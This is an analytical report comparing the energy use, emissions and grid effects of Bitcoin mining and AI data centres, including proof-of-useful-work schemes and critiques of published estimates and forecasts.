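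A proof-of-stake system can confiscate the attacker's deposit without touching anyone else's. The paper proves that this works if honest participants stay online, messages arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, an attacker can sell their coins before anyone notices the attack. Ethereum has therefore gained a protection that Bitcoin lacks, but a severe network failure or a very rich attacker could defeat it.

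### Attempts to make mining useful

A third option, which researchers now call proof of useful work, is to keep the work but make it useful for something else. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, who proposed proof of work in 1992 to deter spam, already hoped for a version that would serve "some additional purpose".

A suitable puzzle has to meet several conditions that hashing meets easily:

- It must be tied to its block, so that nobody can prepare an answer in advance or steal someone else's.
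- Its difficulty must be adjustable, so that blocks keep arriving at the right pace.
- Checking an answer must take far less work than finding it.
- A miner with twice the computing power should win about twice as often. Otherwise the fastest miner wins nearly every block.

Training a model meets some of these conditions only awkwardly. *Coin.AI*, the 2019 proposal to replace guessing with training, tied the work to the block by using a hash to set the model's design. The miner combines the previous block's hash, the new payments and a nonce, and the resulting hash sets features such as the number of layers in the model the miner must train. This prevents miners from training a model in advance, but they train designs picked more or less at random instead of models that someone needs.

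The difficulty is also hard to control, because nobody knows beforehand how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. *Coin.AI* starts with a high required score and lowers it until someone's model qualifies. Checking a model's score is fairly easy, since running a model takes much less work than training it. But every checker needs the test data, and a miner who sees it early can train a model to memorise the answers.

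Even when the scheme works, only one model wins each block and the others no longer count, so much of the training is duplicated. A race that lasts minutes is also very different from a training run like Grok 4's, which used a huge number of closely connected chips for months.

*SEDULity* (2025) describes a later scheme for mining through training, which inserts randomness into the training steps to stop miners from stealing a solution or using the same one twice. The paper also notes that the work must take a lot of computation compared with the amount of data miners must upload, which rules out many small but useful tasks.

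### Mining with matrix multiplication

A more promising approach uses the arithmetic inside AI models. Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, designed a puzzle that a miner can solve while multiplying any two matrices A and B:

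1. The miner takes a fresh random seed, which in a blockchain would come from the latest block, and uses it to generate two tables of noise, E and F.
2. The miner multiplies (A + E) by (B + F) in small tiles and calculates hashes of the intermediate results. A low enough hash wins the block.
3. The miner subtracts the effect of the noise and is left with A × B, the product that the AI model needed.

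It is difficult to design noise that takes little computation to remove but that miners cannot exploit. Removing fully random noise would require two more full multiplications, tripling the work. Komargodski and colleagues instead use low-rank noise, which has a simple internal structure. If the matrices have 40,000 rows and columns and the noise has rank 100, multiplying by the noise takes about 1/400 as many operations as the main multiplication.

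If the noise is simple, a miner could cheat by choosing matrices full of zeros, so that only the noise remained, and calculating the final product quickly. The puzzle therefore uses the intermediate results. The designers argue that a miner has to do nearly all the normal work to obtain these, even when A and B are zero. They haven't proved this, and the scheme's security rests on a new mathematical conjecture. In the simplest version, checkers also have to repeat the multiplication, though the designers describe the final scheme as more efficient.

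A miner gets the same reward for multiplying matrices of zeros as for multiplying real data, because both take the same amount of work. Solving the puzzle shows only that the miner did the multiplication, not that anyone wanted the result.

Pearl, a blockchain based on this scheme, has run into this problem since its launch in April 2026. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reported on a study that found Pearl's miners were multiplying random matrices and producing "zero useful AI computation". The headline's 112 MW is exactly 350 W per card, so it is probably the number of cards multiplied by their rated power.

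方 (2026) reported in *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* that by September the AI company Together AI was selling inference through Pearl at more than 25% below the usual price. Newly issued Pearl coins paid for the discount, and most of the network's computing power was still not doing paid AI work.

### How useful work changes the security argument

If mining also produces something valuable, an attacker can sell it and recover part of the cost of the attack. Critics call this being paid to attack. Pass (2026), who wrote *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* while consulting for Pearl's developer, replies that honest miners receive the same income and that competition among them eliminates the extra profit.

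Pass gives an example in which a unit of computing costs $1 and its useful output sells for 77 cents, so the net cost of mining is 23 cents per unit. Miners keep adding machines until their combined net cost equals the block reward. Under Pass's other assumptions, the network ends up with about 3.3 times the hashrate of an ordinary proof-of-work system with the same reward. An attacker pays less for each unit but needs 3.3 times as many, and the net cost of matching the network still equals the block reward.

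This answers the objection as stated, but it covers only the running cost of an attack, which Budish considers too low to protect valuable records. Bitcoin has extra protection because its mining machines would become worthless after an attack. Pearl's miners use ordinary graphics cards, which an attacker could rent for a day or sell to an AI company afterwards.

Pass's equations also imply that, with free competition, total spending on computing equals the block rewards plus whatever customers pay for inference, whether mining and inference are combined or separate industries. If the rewards are small compared with the inference market, useful mining therefore saves no computing or energy. The rewards pay for a higher hashrate, and customers get the same amount of inference at the same price.

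In Pass's example, the rewards only lower the price of inference once they exceed 30% of what customers spend on it. Customers then buy more inference, so the benefit is extra AI output, and total computing rises. A blockchain could use less energy by paying miners less, but that is also true with ordinary hashing, and attacks would become cheaper in both cases.

Outside income can also favour some miners over others. *Proof of Work With External Utilities* (2025) finds that this income strengthens a network when access to useful work is evenly spread. Access to AI work is uneven, and a company the size of OpenAI could mine at a discount few independent miners could match.

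## The comparison in numbers

At the end of 2025, Bitcoin miners were using about 190 TWh of electricity a year, or 0.6% of what the world generates. AI data centres probably reached the same rate within a few months of then, and have since passed it. No single model comes close to either total. Training GPT-3 took about as much electricity as miners use in four minutes, and training Grok 4 took about as much as they use in 14 hours.

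### How researchers estimate Bitcoin's consumption

Nobody meters the Bitcoin network as a whole, and miners don't have to register anywhere. But anyone can work out the hashrate from the difficulty and the time between blocks, both of which are public. The number that researchers lack is the energy the machines use per guess:

power = hashrate × energy per guess × PUE

The energy a mining machine uses per guess is usually stated in joules per terahash (a trillion guesses). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 mining firms for its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The least efficient firm's machines used 71.4 joules per terahash and the most efficient firm's used 18.0, so a wrong assumption about the typical machine could make an estimate of total energy use badly wrong.

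The same centre publishes a daily estimate, the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the index assumes that miners pay $0.05 per kWh and run only machines that earn at least the cost of their own electricity. It has three versions:

- The floor assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine available, with 1% extra for cooling and other overhead.
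- The ceiling assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still pays for its electricity, with 20% extra.
- The best guess assumes a mix of profitable machines, with 10% extra.

In late November 2026 the network was computing 1,038 exahashes a second. The best machines on sale in early 2025 used 12 joules per terahash, which would put the network's minimum electricity use at about 110 TWh a year. Manufacturers had announced machines that use less than 10 joules per terahash, which would lower the minimum to about 92 TWh. A machine broke even at 21.8 joules per terahash, so the maximum is about 238 TWh.

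That ceiling is higher than the 198 TWh that miners could have bought at the same price with their entire income, because the index tests profitability using only the machine's own electricity and adds the 20% overhead afterwards. The 198 TWh figure is the more believable maximum.

The best guess depends on which machines miners run. Until 2023, the index gave every profitable machine model from the previous five years an equal share of the hashrate. Neumueller (2023) explains in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that this method became inaccurate whenever mining was very profitable, because it included obsolete machines that could have covered their electricity costs, even if their owners had long since got rid of them. In December 2017, most of the machines in the index's calculation belonged to two series that had gone on sale in 2013 and 2014.

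Neumueller compared the model with sales by Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. Machines less than a year old made up 45% of the computing power that Canaan had sold from 2017 to 2021, but only 12% of the computing power in the model at the end of 2021. US import records also suggested that new machines supplied most of the computing power. Scaled up to the whole world, the machines imported in the year to March 2023 would have added about 147 exahashes a second, compared with an actual increase of 131.

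The index now gives a machine less weight each year, drops it after five years, and allows two months for delivery. The revision lowered the estimates from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh for 2021 and from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh for 2022. *Web3 Meets AI Marketplace* had put Bitcoin above Sweden's 132 TWh in 2022, which now looks much too high. Even the revised estimates may be slightly high, because new machines still account for only 21% of the model's hashrate at the end of 2021. But Canaan has less than a fifth of the market, and its customers may not be typical.

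### From 138 TWh to 190 TWh

The most often quoted figure for Bitcoin's electricity use is Cambridge's estimate of 138 TWh a year, based on the network as of 30 June 2024. The surveyed firms, which ran 48% of the network, used an average of 28.2 joules per terahash, weighted by size. At that day's hashrate of 558.7 exahashes a second, the whole network would draw 15.8 GW, or 138 TWh over a year. Cambridge's electricity index gave 137.4 TWh for the same date, and the Cambridge researchers take the agreement as a reason for confidence.

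The survey and index figures agree partly by chance. The survey figure excludes cooling, while the index figure is based on more efficient machines, at 25.3 joules per terahash, plus 10% for overhead. Adding the same 10% to the survey figure would raise it to about 152 TWh.

June 2024 was also a low point. The index was 180 TWh in March 2024, fell after the April halving, and was back up to 183 TWh by the end of December. Van Rooyen (2026) is therefore wrong to claim, in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, that Bitcoin uses about 138 TWh or that the figure "has barely moved in years".

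The newest figure is 190 TWh for December 2025. Neumueller presented it at an investors' conference as an advance result from the second edition of the Cambridge report, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. The new survey covers just over half the hashrate. The centre expected to publish the second edition later in 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December, so the figure is still preliminary.

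The 38% increase in that headline is relative to the low point of June 2024. Relative to the index's 183 TWh for December 2024, it is only 4%. The two figures come from different methods, but most of the growth probably happened in the second half of 2024.

Miners may well be using less than 190 TWh now. In late 2025 the hashrate was around 1,100 exahashes a second, so 190 TWh implies about 20 joules per terahash. At the same efficiency, the late November 2026 hashrate of 1,038 exahashes a second would take about 180 TWh, and newer machines would lower that further. Miners' income also suggests a lower figure. The median miner in the 2024 survey paid 4.5 cents per kWh. At that rate, 190 TWh would cost $8.6 billion, or 86% of what all miners were earning at November's prices.

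### One model against the whole network

At 190 TWh a year, the network draws a steady 21.7 GW. Dividing the energy of a training run by that rate gives the time miners take to use the same amount:

| What is compared | Energy | Equivalent mining time |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, final training | 230 MWh | 38 seconds |
| GPT-3, final training | 1,287 MWh | 3.6 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, three models | 27,500 MWh | 76 minutes |
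| Grok 4, final training | 310,000 MWh | 14 hours |
| Grok 4 with experiments and failed runs (assumed) | 1.5 TWh | 3 days |
| All AI training and research in 2025 (assumed) | 52 TWh | 100 days |

The last row assumes that training and research take a third of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. This share is a rough figure, but the earlier evidence on spending suggests it is possible. On that assumption, the training and research behind all AI models use as much electricity as months of mining, while training one finished model uses as much as minutes or hours of mining.

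The choice of estimate for Bitcoin's electricity use matters much less. If the network uses 138 TWh a year rather than 190 TWh, training Grok 4 took as much electricity as 20 hours of mining instead of 14. Developers would have to train about 600 models like Grok 4 in a year to match the higher estimate, or about 130 if each model needed 1.5 TWh in total.

A different yardstick can make the same training run look enormous. In an opinion article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Farrow (2025), in *Musings on LLMs*, writes that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took "43 gigawatts" of electricity, compared with "854 megawatts" to mine one bitcoin in July 2025. Both should be watt-hours. The GPT-4 estimate comes from leaked information about the number of chips and the length of the run:

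3,125 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours × 90 days = 43.9 GWh

On these figures, training GPT-4 took as much electricity as mining 51 bitcoins. Miners produce 450 new bitcoins a day, so mining 51 takes less than three hours. Farrow also compares the training run with about 80 long-haul flights.

Writing gigawatts for gigawatt-hours matters because 43 GW would be twice the power of the entire Bitcoin network. The servers that trained GPT-4 drew about 20 MW, less than a thousandth of the network's power. Farrow makes the same mistake with inference, giving ChatGPT's consumption as 0.3 watts, rather than watt-hours, per query.

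The electricity used to mine one bitcoin also varies. At Farrow's figure of 854 MWh per coin, a year's new coins take 140 TWh, which matches the low estimate from 2024. At 190 TWh a year, each new coin takes about 1,160 MWh, and GPT-4's training equals 38 bitcoins instead of 51. The next halving, due around 2028, will cut the number of new coins in half. If miners still used 190 TWh a year, each coin would take twice as much electricity and GPT-4's training would equal 19 bitcoins.

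### What the AI totals count

For the AI sector in 2025 there are four widely used figures, and they differ by a factor of almost three when converted to the same unit:

| Estimate | Figure | Over a full year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 155 TWh in 2025 | 155 TWh | Data centres focused on AI, including cooling |
| Gartner | 95 TWh in 2025 | 95 TWh | AI servers only |
| Epoch AI | About 30 GW at the end of 2025 | 263 TWh | All AI chips sold, at full power, with overhead |
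| De Vries-Gao | 23 GW at the end of 2025 | 201 TWh | Forecast of the power AI systems would draw |

The IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres covers whole buildings. Our World in Data cautions that the distinction between these and other data centres isn't clear-cut. For example, the electricity used by a translation model in an ordinary data centre is counted in the 330 TWh for other data centres.

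Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reports a forecast by Gartner, a market research company, that servers built for AI will use 175 TWh in 2026, up 84% in a year, and 258 TWh in 2027. These figures exclude cooling, which Gartner lists separately. For 2026, it expects conventional servers and cooling to use 195 TWh each, bringing the total for all data centres to 565 TWh.

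This allows a direct comparison between Gartner's figure and the IEA's. In 2025, AI servers used a third of all server electricity. Assigning them a third of the electricity used for cooling as well adds about 52 TWh and brings AI's total to 148 TWh, close to the IEA's 155 TWh. The same calculation for 2026 gives 267 TWh.

Those totals may be too high, since they assume more than 50% extra for cooling and other overhead, and the new data centres that house most AI servers are more efficient than average. With 20% extra, AI would have used 114 TWh in 2025 and would use 210 TWh in 2026. Overhead would then explain only about a third of the 2025 gap between Gartner and the IEA, rather than most of it.

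Epoch AI's 30 GW is the capacity needed to run the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at full power. Its researchers counted the chips using the companies' financial reports and multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The chips alone would draw more than 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. But some chips were probably still waiting to be installed, and even busy chips rarely draw their full rated power. If all the chips had been running at 70% of their rated power, the level Epoch AI assumes for inference, the total with supporting equipment would have been 21 GW.

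The 30 GW figure is for the end of the year, so it also isn't directly comparable with the IEA's total for the whole year. The IEA's 155 TWh is an average of 17.7 GW over 2025, and companies were adding chips throughout the year. De Vries-Gao's 23 GW is also for the end of the year.

Some totals for data-centre electricity use include cryptocurrency mining, so comparing them with Bitcoin's use would count Bitcoin on both sides. The IEA's total for 2025 is 485 TWh without mining. The Energy Institute, an industry body, publishes a total of 788 TWh, with mining included, from the financial data company S&P Global. Our World in Data puts mining at 150 to 200 TWh, which accounts for up to two thirds of the difference.

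The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in method. S&P starts from the capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it operators use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's energy use more directly. Neither organisation publishes enough detail for outsiders to confirm this.

Estimates for Bitcoin start from better data than estimates for AI, because researchers know how many guesses the network makes and have to estimate only the efficiency of the machines. AI companies rarely publish their consumption, so researchers have to estimate the number of chips, how busy the chips are, and how much power the rest of the building needs. Mytton reviewed 258 past estimates of data-centre energy use from 46 publications and judged only two sources reliable. Estimates for the United States have since become more consistent, and three leading sources put the consumption of all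 its data centres at 176 to 192 TWh in 2023 or 2024.

### When AI passed Bitcoin

The date depends on which AI figure one uses and which Bitcoin figure one sets it against. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, as Spencer Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. If it grew steadily, the average of 155 TWh a year was the actual rate in the middle of 2025, and the rate at any other time follows from the growth. Gartner's figures for 2025 and 2026 allow the same calculation:

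| AI estimate | Passes 138 TWh a year | Passes 190 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, AI-focused data centres | March 2025 | End of December 2025 |
| Gartner, servers and a proportional share of cooling | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Gartner, servers and 20% overhead | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Gartner, servers only | February 2026 | August 2026 |

A writer could therefore date the crossing anywhere from March 2025 to August 2026 while citing every source correctly. The middle column is the wrong one to use, though, because Bitcoin's electricity use had already risen well above 138 TWh by the end of 2024. The bottom row is also unfair to Bitcoin, because it counts the electricity used by AI servers but not by the equipment that supports them.

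That leaves a period from December 2025 to May 2026 for the crossing. If the 190 TWh, like the 138 TWh before it, excludes cooling, then adding 10% raises Bitcoin to 209 TWh and moves the IEA date to late March 2026. But bitcoin's price and hashrate fell during 2026, which would have made the crossing earlier. Growth at AI data centres could also have slowed. If it had dropped after mid-2025 to the 25% a year implied by the IEA's projection for 2030, AI would have passed 190 TWh in June 2026.

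De Vries-Gao's forecast that AI would overtake Bitcoin by the end of 2025 was either right or a few months too early. The forecast that AI would draw 23 GW was also close. The IEA's figures imply about 21.7 GW on the last day of the year, and 70% of Epoch AI's capacity estimate is 21 GW.

By late 2026, AI clearly uses more electricity than Bitcoin mining. Gartner expects AI servers to use 210 to 267 TWh in 2026, including cooling, while Bitcoin was using electricity at a rate of perhaps 180 TWh a year in November. Van Rooyen's statement in September that AI had "already drawn level" was out of date by November.

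Some electricity use is also shifting from mining to AI as mining companies convert their sites. The amount seems small so far. Only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's new survey had given any power to AI or similar computing, although more than 40% of the rest said they were definitely looking into it.

### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have made large errors about both technologies. In *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C* (2018), Mora and colleagues projected that Bitcoin could push warming past that threshold in less than three decades if people adopted it as quickly as other popular technologies. They assumed that energy use would grow with the number of transactions. But miners' spending follows their income, and limited block space keeps the network to roughly 100 million transactions a year.

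In *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions* (2019), Masanet and colleagues replied that the assumed growth was far too fast and that the calculation included old machines that no longer made a profit. Cambridge later found a fault similar to the second in its own index, though the effect there was much smaller.

Critics have so far been right that Bitcoin's electricity use would keep rising. It roughly doubled between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024. Over the same period the hashrate rose by 455%, so extrapolating from the hashrate alone would have overestimated electricity use by a factor of about 2.6. The Cambridge researchers warn against such forecasts because more efficient machines offset much of the growth in hashrate.

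In 2022, Patterson and colleagues forecast that the carbon footprint of AI training would level off and then shrink. The forecast has done badly, since the sector's totals show no sign of a plateau. They had good evidence at the time, because machine learning's share of Google's energy use had stayed steady from 2019 to 2021 while the company's use of AI grew. Their forecast was also conditional, and it concerned emissions, which could still fall if the electricity became cleaner.

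Few readers in 2023 would have expected AI's electricity use to grow so quickly, and warnings that sounded alarming then now look modest. By Gartner's figures, AI servers used more than 85.4 TWh in 2025. De Vries had estimated in 2023 that the servers Nvidia might ship in 2027 would use that much a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gartner's covers all AI servers in use and de Vries's covers only a single year's shipments from one company.

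The IEA has barely changed its projection for data centres as a whole. In 2025 it projected that they would use 945 TWh in 2030, and a year later it raised this to 950 TWh (currentclimatedp, *The IEA Weighs in*). The agency expects bottlenecks to hold back growth in the near term but sees room for more later (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). In November 2026 it was still warning that demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

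The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh has been steady but may still be inaccurate. Reaching it would take growth of about 14% a year, and demand grew by 17% in 2025. Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh in 2030, and Our World in Data mentions critics who consider the IEA one of the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

BloombergNEF, which researches energy markets, has instead raised its forecasts repeatedly. One of its earlier outlooks, reported in Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants*, predicted that data centres would use 4.5% of the world's electricity by 2035. In November 2026, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) put the share at 7%, or 2,354 TWh. Reaching that level from the IEA's forecast of 950 TWh in 2030 would require growth of 20% a year for five years.

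BloombergNEF's forecasts for the United States have risen even faster. In *Power for AI*, Kou and Limandibhratha expected American data centres to need 78 GW by 2035. BloombergNEF then raised this by 36% to 106 GW, partly because developers were announcing much larger projects, as Utility Dive reported. By July 2026 it expected about 118 GW as early as 2030 and 207 GW by 2033, according to Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). The latest forecast comes from a chip-based model, so part of the increase may reflect a change of method.

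Mytton is sceptical of the highest forecasts, because companies have a strong financial reason to improve efficiency and past alarms tended to overlook this. In the 2010s, digital services grew rapidly while data centres' electricity use rose far more slowly. But much of that saving came from moving work from inefficient office server rooms to large modern data centres. AI companies started out in such centres, so they cannot save energy the same way. Mytton also points out that an announced data centre uses no power until it is built. A shortage of chips, grid connections or money could stop a developer from building it, as could local opposition.

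Bitcoin's future electricity consumption is uncertain because nobody can predict its price. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030. After the next halving, miners will receive about 82,000 new bitcoins a year. Even if they spent all their income from these coins on electricity at $0.05 per kWh, a bitcoin would have to cost about $283,000 for them to afford 465 TWh. That is nearly five times its price in late November 2026.

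## From electricity to emissions, grids and hardware

Around the end of 2025, AI data centres and Bitcoin miners were each using electricity at a rate of about 190 TWh a year. Their emissions were probably not equal, because a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant releases far more carbon dioxide than one from a dam:

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 g/kWh and gas plants roughly 400 g/kWh, so generating a terawatt-hour emits about 1 million tonnes with coal and 0.4 million with gas.

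The emissions from a computation depend on the grid that powers it. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) lists the grids that supply the American data centres of Apple, Google and Meta, with carbon intensities from 170 to 460 g/kWh. A training run of 310 GWh, the estimate for Grok 4, would emit about 53,000 tonnes of CO2 on the cleanest of these grids and about 143,000 tonnes on the dirtiest.

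### Emissions at equal electricity use

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that Bitcoin mining emits 39.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year from 138 TWh of electricity, or about 288 g/kWh. The preliminary figures for December 2025 are 48 million tonnes from 190 TWh, or about 253 g/kWh. Emissions rose by about 20% while electricity use rose by 38%. According to The Energy Mag, the low-carbon share of miners' electricity grew from 52.4% to 59.4%, and hydropower overtook natural gas as their largest source.

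These shares come from what mining firms report about their own supply, and the firms surveyed run only about half the network. In the first survey, 75.4% of the reported activity was in the United States and 2.6% in Kazakhstan. Cambridge's map for December 2021 put 38% of mining in the United States, 21% in China and 13% in Kazakhstan. Some miners have moved since then, but the Cambridge researchers acknowledge that the survey over-represents American firms and under-represents countries such as Russia.

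Part of the apparent improvement may also come from a change in the sample, because the second survey reached more miners in Ethiopia, which has abundant hydropower. If the half of the network outside the survey ran on a coal-heavy mix of 500 g/kWh, Bitcoin's emissions would be about 72 million tonnes instead of 48 million.

No comparable survey exists for AI. De Vries-Gao checked the environmental reports of eleven large technology companies and found that none published separate figures for AI. The estimate for AI therefore uses the average emissions per kWh for all data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) attributed 182 million tonnes of CO2 to 460 TWh of data-centre electricity in 2024, or 396 g/kWh. The American companies' own reports imply 320 to 350 g/kWh, and those of the Chinese companies imply 640 g/kWh for Baidu and 570 g/kWh for Tencent.

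Multiplying a carbon intensity of 396 g/kWh by AI's estimated power demand gives emissions of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for 2025. Both ends of the range assume constant demand for the full year. The low end uses the 9.4 GW that AI drew at the end of 2024, and the high end uses the 23 GW forecast for the end of 2025. The range doesn't include uncertainty about carbon intensity. The IEA's estimate of 155 TWh for the year gives about 61 million tonnes.

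A Harvard-led team took a more detailed approach for the United States, described in Dominici (2026), *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. The team listed 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class, and checked each one against satellite images. It estimated each site's electricity use from its capacity, then matched the site to the mix of power plants in its region. For the year to April 2025, it estimated that the sites used 68 to 99 TWh, causing 21 to 31 million tonnes of CO2 emissions. The central estimates are 82 TWh, as Edwards (2026) reports in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, and 25.7 million tonnes, which together imply 313 g of CO2 per kWh.

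The team's June 2026 preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), gave a much higher estimate of 45 million tonnes from the same 82 TWh, or 545 g/kWh. It also put 90% of the electricity demand on grids dirtier than the national average, while Dominici now puts the share at about a quarter.

The published figure is more believable, because both versions attribute about 15% of the electricity to coal and 38% to gas, and that mix emits about 300 g/kWh at typical rates. De Vries-Gao had already questioned the estimate of 548 g/kWh from an earlier preprint by the same group, because it was well above the 2018 level and the researchers hadn't explained the increase.

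| Electricity use | Amount | Emissions | Carbon intensity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, rate in June 2024 | 138 TWh | 39.8 million tonnes | 288 g/kWh | Cambridge |
| Bitcoin, rate in December 2025 | 190 TWh | 48 million tonnes | 253 g/kWh | Cambridge, preliminary |
| 403 US hyperscale data centres, 2024–25 | 82 TWh | 25.7 million tonnes | 313 g/kWh | Harvard-led team |
| All data centres, 2024 | 460 TWh | 182 million tonnes | 396 g/kWh | IEA |
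| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 170 million tonnes | 351 g/kWh | Öko-Institut |

The figure in the last row, from Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, is a minimum. All three data-centre rows include non-AI work, such as photo storage and payroll processing.

At 190 TWh a year, AI would emit 60 to 75 million tonnes on these intensities, at least a quarter more than Bitcoin's 48 million. But the Bitcoin figure relies on what miners report about their electricity supply, while the AI figures use the average for each grid. If miners' electricity had the average American intensity, about 320 g/kWh, they would emit 61 million tonnes, and most or all of the gap could disappear. AI's electricity is probably dirtier than Bitcoin's, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on how much electricity each uses.

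AI's emissions are also likely to grow faster. A 2025 study in *Nature Sustainability* projected that AI servers in the United States alone would emit 24 to 44 million tonnes a year by 2030. The researchers equated this to the emissions of 5 to 10 million cars. The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* corrects a widely shared version that gave the lower figure as 24 million cars instead of 24 million tonnes.

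### Average, marginal and purchased electricity

The Harvard-led team used average carbon intensity, which divides a region's emissions among all its customers in proportion to their electricity use. Marginal carbon intensity measures the emissions from plants that generate more when someone switches on another machine. Wind, solar and nuclear plants are usually already producing all they can, so the extra electricity mostly comes from gas or coal.

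Several of the same researchers had used the marginal method for Bitcoin. In *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) studied the 34 largest American mines from August 2022 to July 2023. They estimated that the mines used 32.3 TWh, 85% of it from fossil-fuel plants. Of those 635 plants, 138 burned coal. Even if all of them had burned gas, the marginal intensity would have been about 340 g/kWh.

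This 85% is a marginal estimate, while the 54% fossil share for hyperscale data centres is an average, so comparing them doesn't show that mines use much dirtier electricity. A marginal estimate for the data centres would probably be well above 54% too. The average is suitable for dividing up responsibility for existing emissions, and the marginal figure is better for deciding whether to switch something on tonight. Neither is quite right for a data centre that will run for twenty years, because steady new demand also leads companies to build power plants, which could be solar farms or gas turbines.

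Carbon intensity also doesn't measure local air pollution. A mine in Calvert City, Kentucky, ranked eighth of the 34 mines in electricity use and eleventh in CO2 emissions, but first in emissions of fine particles, which increase the risk of early death. Much of the extra electricity generated to supply it came from an old coal plant with weak pollution controls. Mines in Kentucky, Tennessee and North Carolina raised fine-particle levels in Metropolis, Illinois, by up to 0.96 micrograms per cubic metre of air, compared with a national limit of 9. The team plans to study the health effects of AI data centres next.

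Technology companies often report much lower emissions than these methods would give, because they subtract clean electricity bought through contracts or certificates. A data centre in Virginia can run at night on local gas and nuclear power while its owner buys certificates from a solar farm in another state. Its "market-based" emissions may be zero, while its "location-based" emissions still reflect the Virginia grid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google claim to match 100% of their electricity with renewables, but as Computing's *Built at any cost* points out, contracting for clean electricity is different from delivering it to the grid.

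The two methods can rank companies differently. Google reports higher market-based emissions than Amazon, but its location-based emissions are lower, at 11.3 million tonnes compared with Amazon's 17.8 million. Purchases can still help if they pay for a wind or solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, but a certificate from a fifty-year-old dam changes very little. All the data-centre intensities in the table ignore certificates, so they are suitable for comparing physical emissions.

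### How each load behaves on a grid

A miner can switch off within minutes and lose only the income from that period, because past guesses don't bring the next block closer. In late November 2026, a mining machine using 20 joules per terahash earned about 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its owner saved money by stopping when electricity cost more than that. An AI chip that rents for $2 an hour and draws 1,050 W with its supporting equipment brings in about $1.90 per kilowatt-hour, 35 times as much, so its owner has little reason to stop for an ordinary rise in electricity prices.

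Texas has a programme for flexible loads of more than 75 MW. According to the Congressional Research Service, miners who take part can avoid charges at peak times, resell electricity they have already bought, and sometimes be paid for offering to cut their use. Supporters see this as a way to manage demand. Critics object to paying miners while other customers face high bills, as happened in the heatwaves of 2022 and 2023.

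Miners seldom switch off for long. The firms in Cambridge's first survey reported cutting their electricity use by 888 GWh in 2023, probably 1–2% of what they would otherwise have used. The 34 American mines used about 94% of the electricity they would have needed to run at full capacity all year. A power grid can still benefit a lot when a load switches off for the hundred most strained hours of the year, but the grid has to supply that load the rest of the time, so annual emissions hardly change.

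Miners can also move to places where few other customers want the electricity. Some have put mobile mines beside gas wells in Texas and North Dakota. Mining with this gas adds little CO2 if the well's owner would otherwise have burned it as waste, but all the emissions are additional if the gas would have stayed in the ground. Some studies find that income from mining helps wind and solar developers recover their costs sooner, while critics say that mining diverts clean electricity from other users.

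AI data centres have some flexibility too. A developer can save a copy of a model and pause training, and jobs such as processing a large archive can wait until night. Chatbot replies are harder to delay, though another data centre may be able to provide them. Researchers at Duke University (2025) estimate that nearly 100 GW of new large loads could connect to American grids if they cut their use at peak times. The estimate is based on spare grid capacity and doesn't cover how often operators would agree to cut back. Because AI data centres earn a high income per kilowatt-hour, their operators would probably do so mainly in exchange for something valuable, such as a grid connection years earlier.

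The flexibility of AI data centres matters more than that of miners because so many data centres are seeking grid connections. By December 2025, the Texas grid operator was tracking requests from large loads totalling about 226 GW, up from 63 GW in 2024. Data centres accounted for about 165 GW (73%) and cryptocurrency mines for about 20 GW (9%). Developers may never build many of these projects, but planners still have to study them.

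Both industries also put pressure on local grids because their facilities cluster. Virginia has 142 of the 403 hyperscale data centres in the Harvard-led study, and they use about 21 TWh a year. Miners began moving to upstate New York for cheap hydropower in 2017, and several communities there temporarily banned new mines. In 2018 the state's regulator allowed municipal utilities to charge miners a separate rate, and in 2022 the state began a two-year pause on certain permits for new mines. Iran and Kazakhstan have restricted mining because of concerns about reliable supply.

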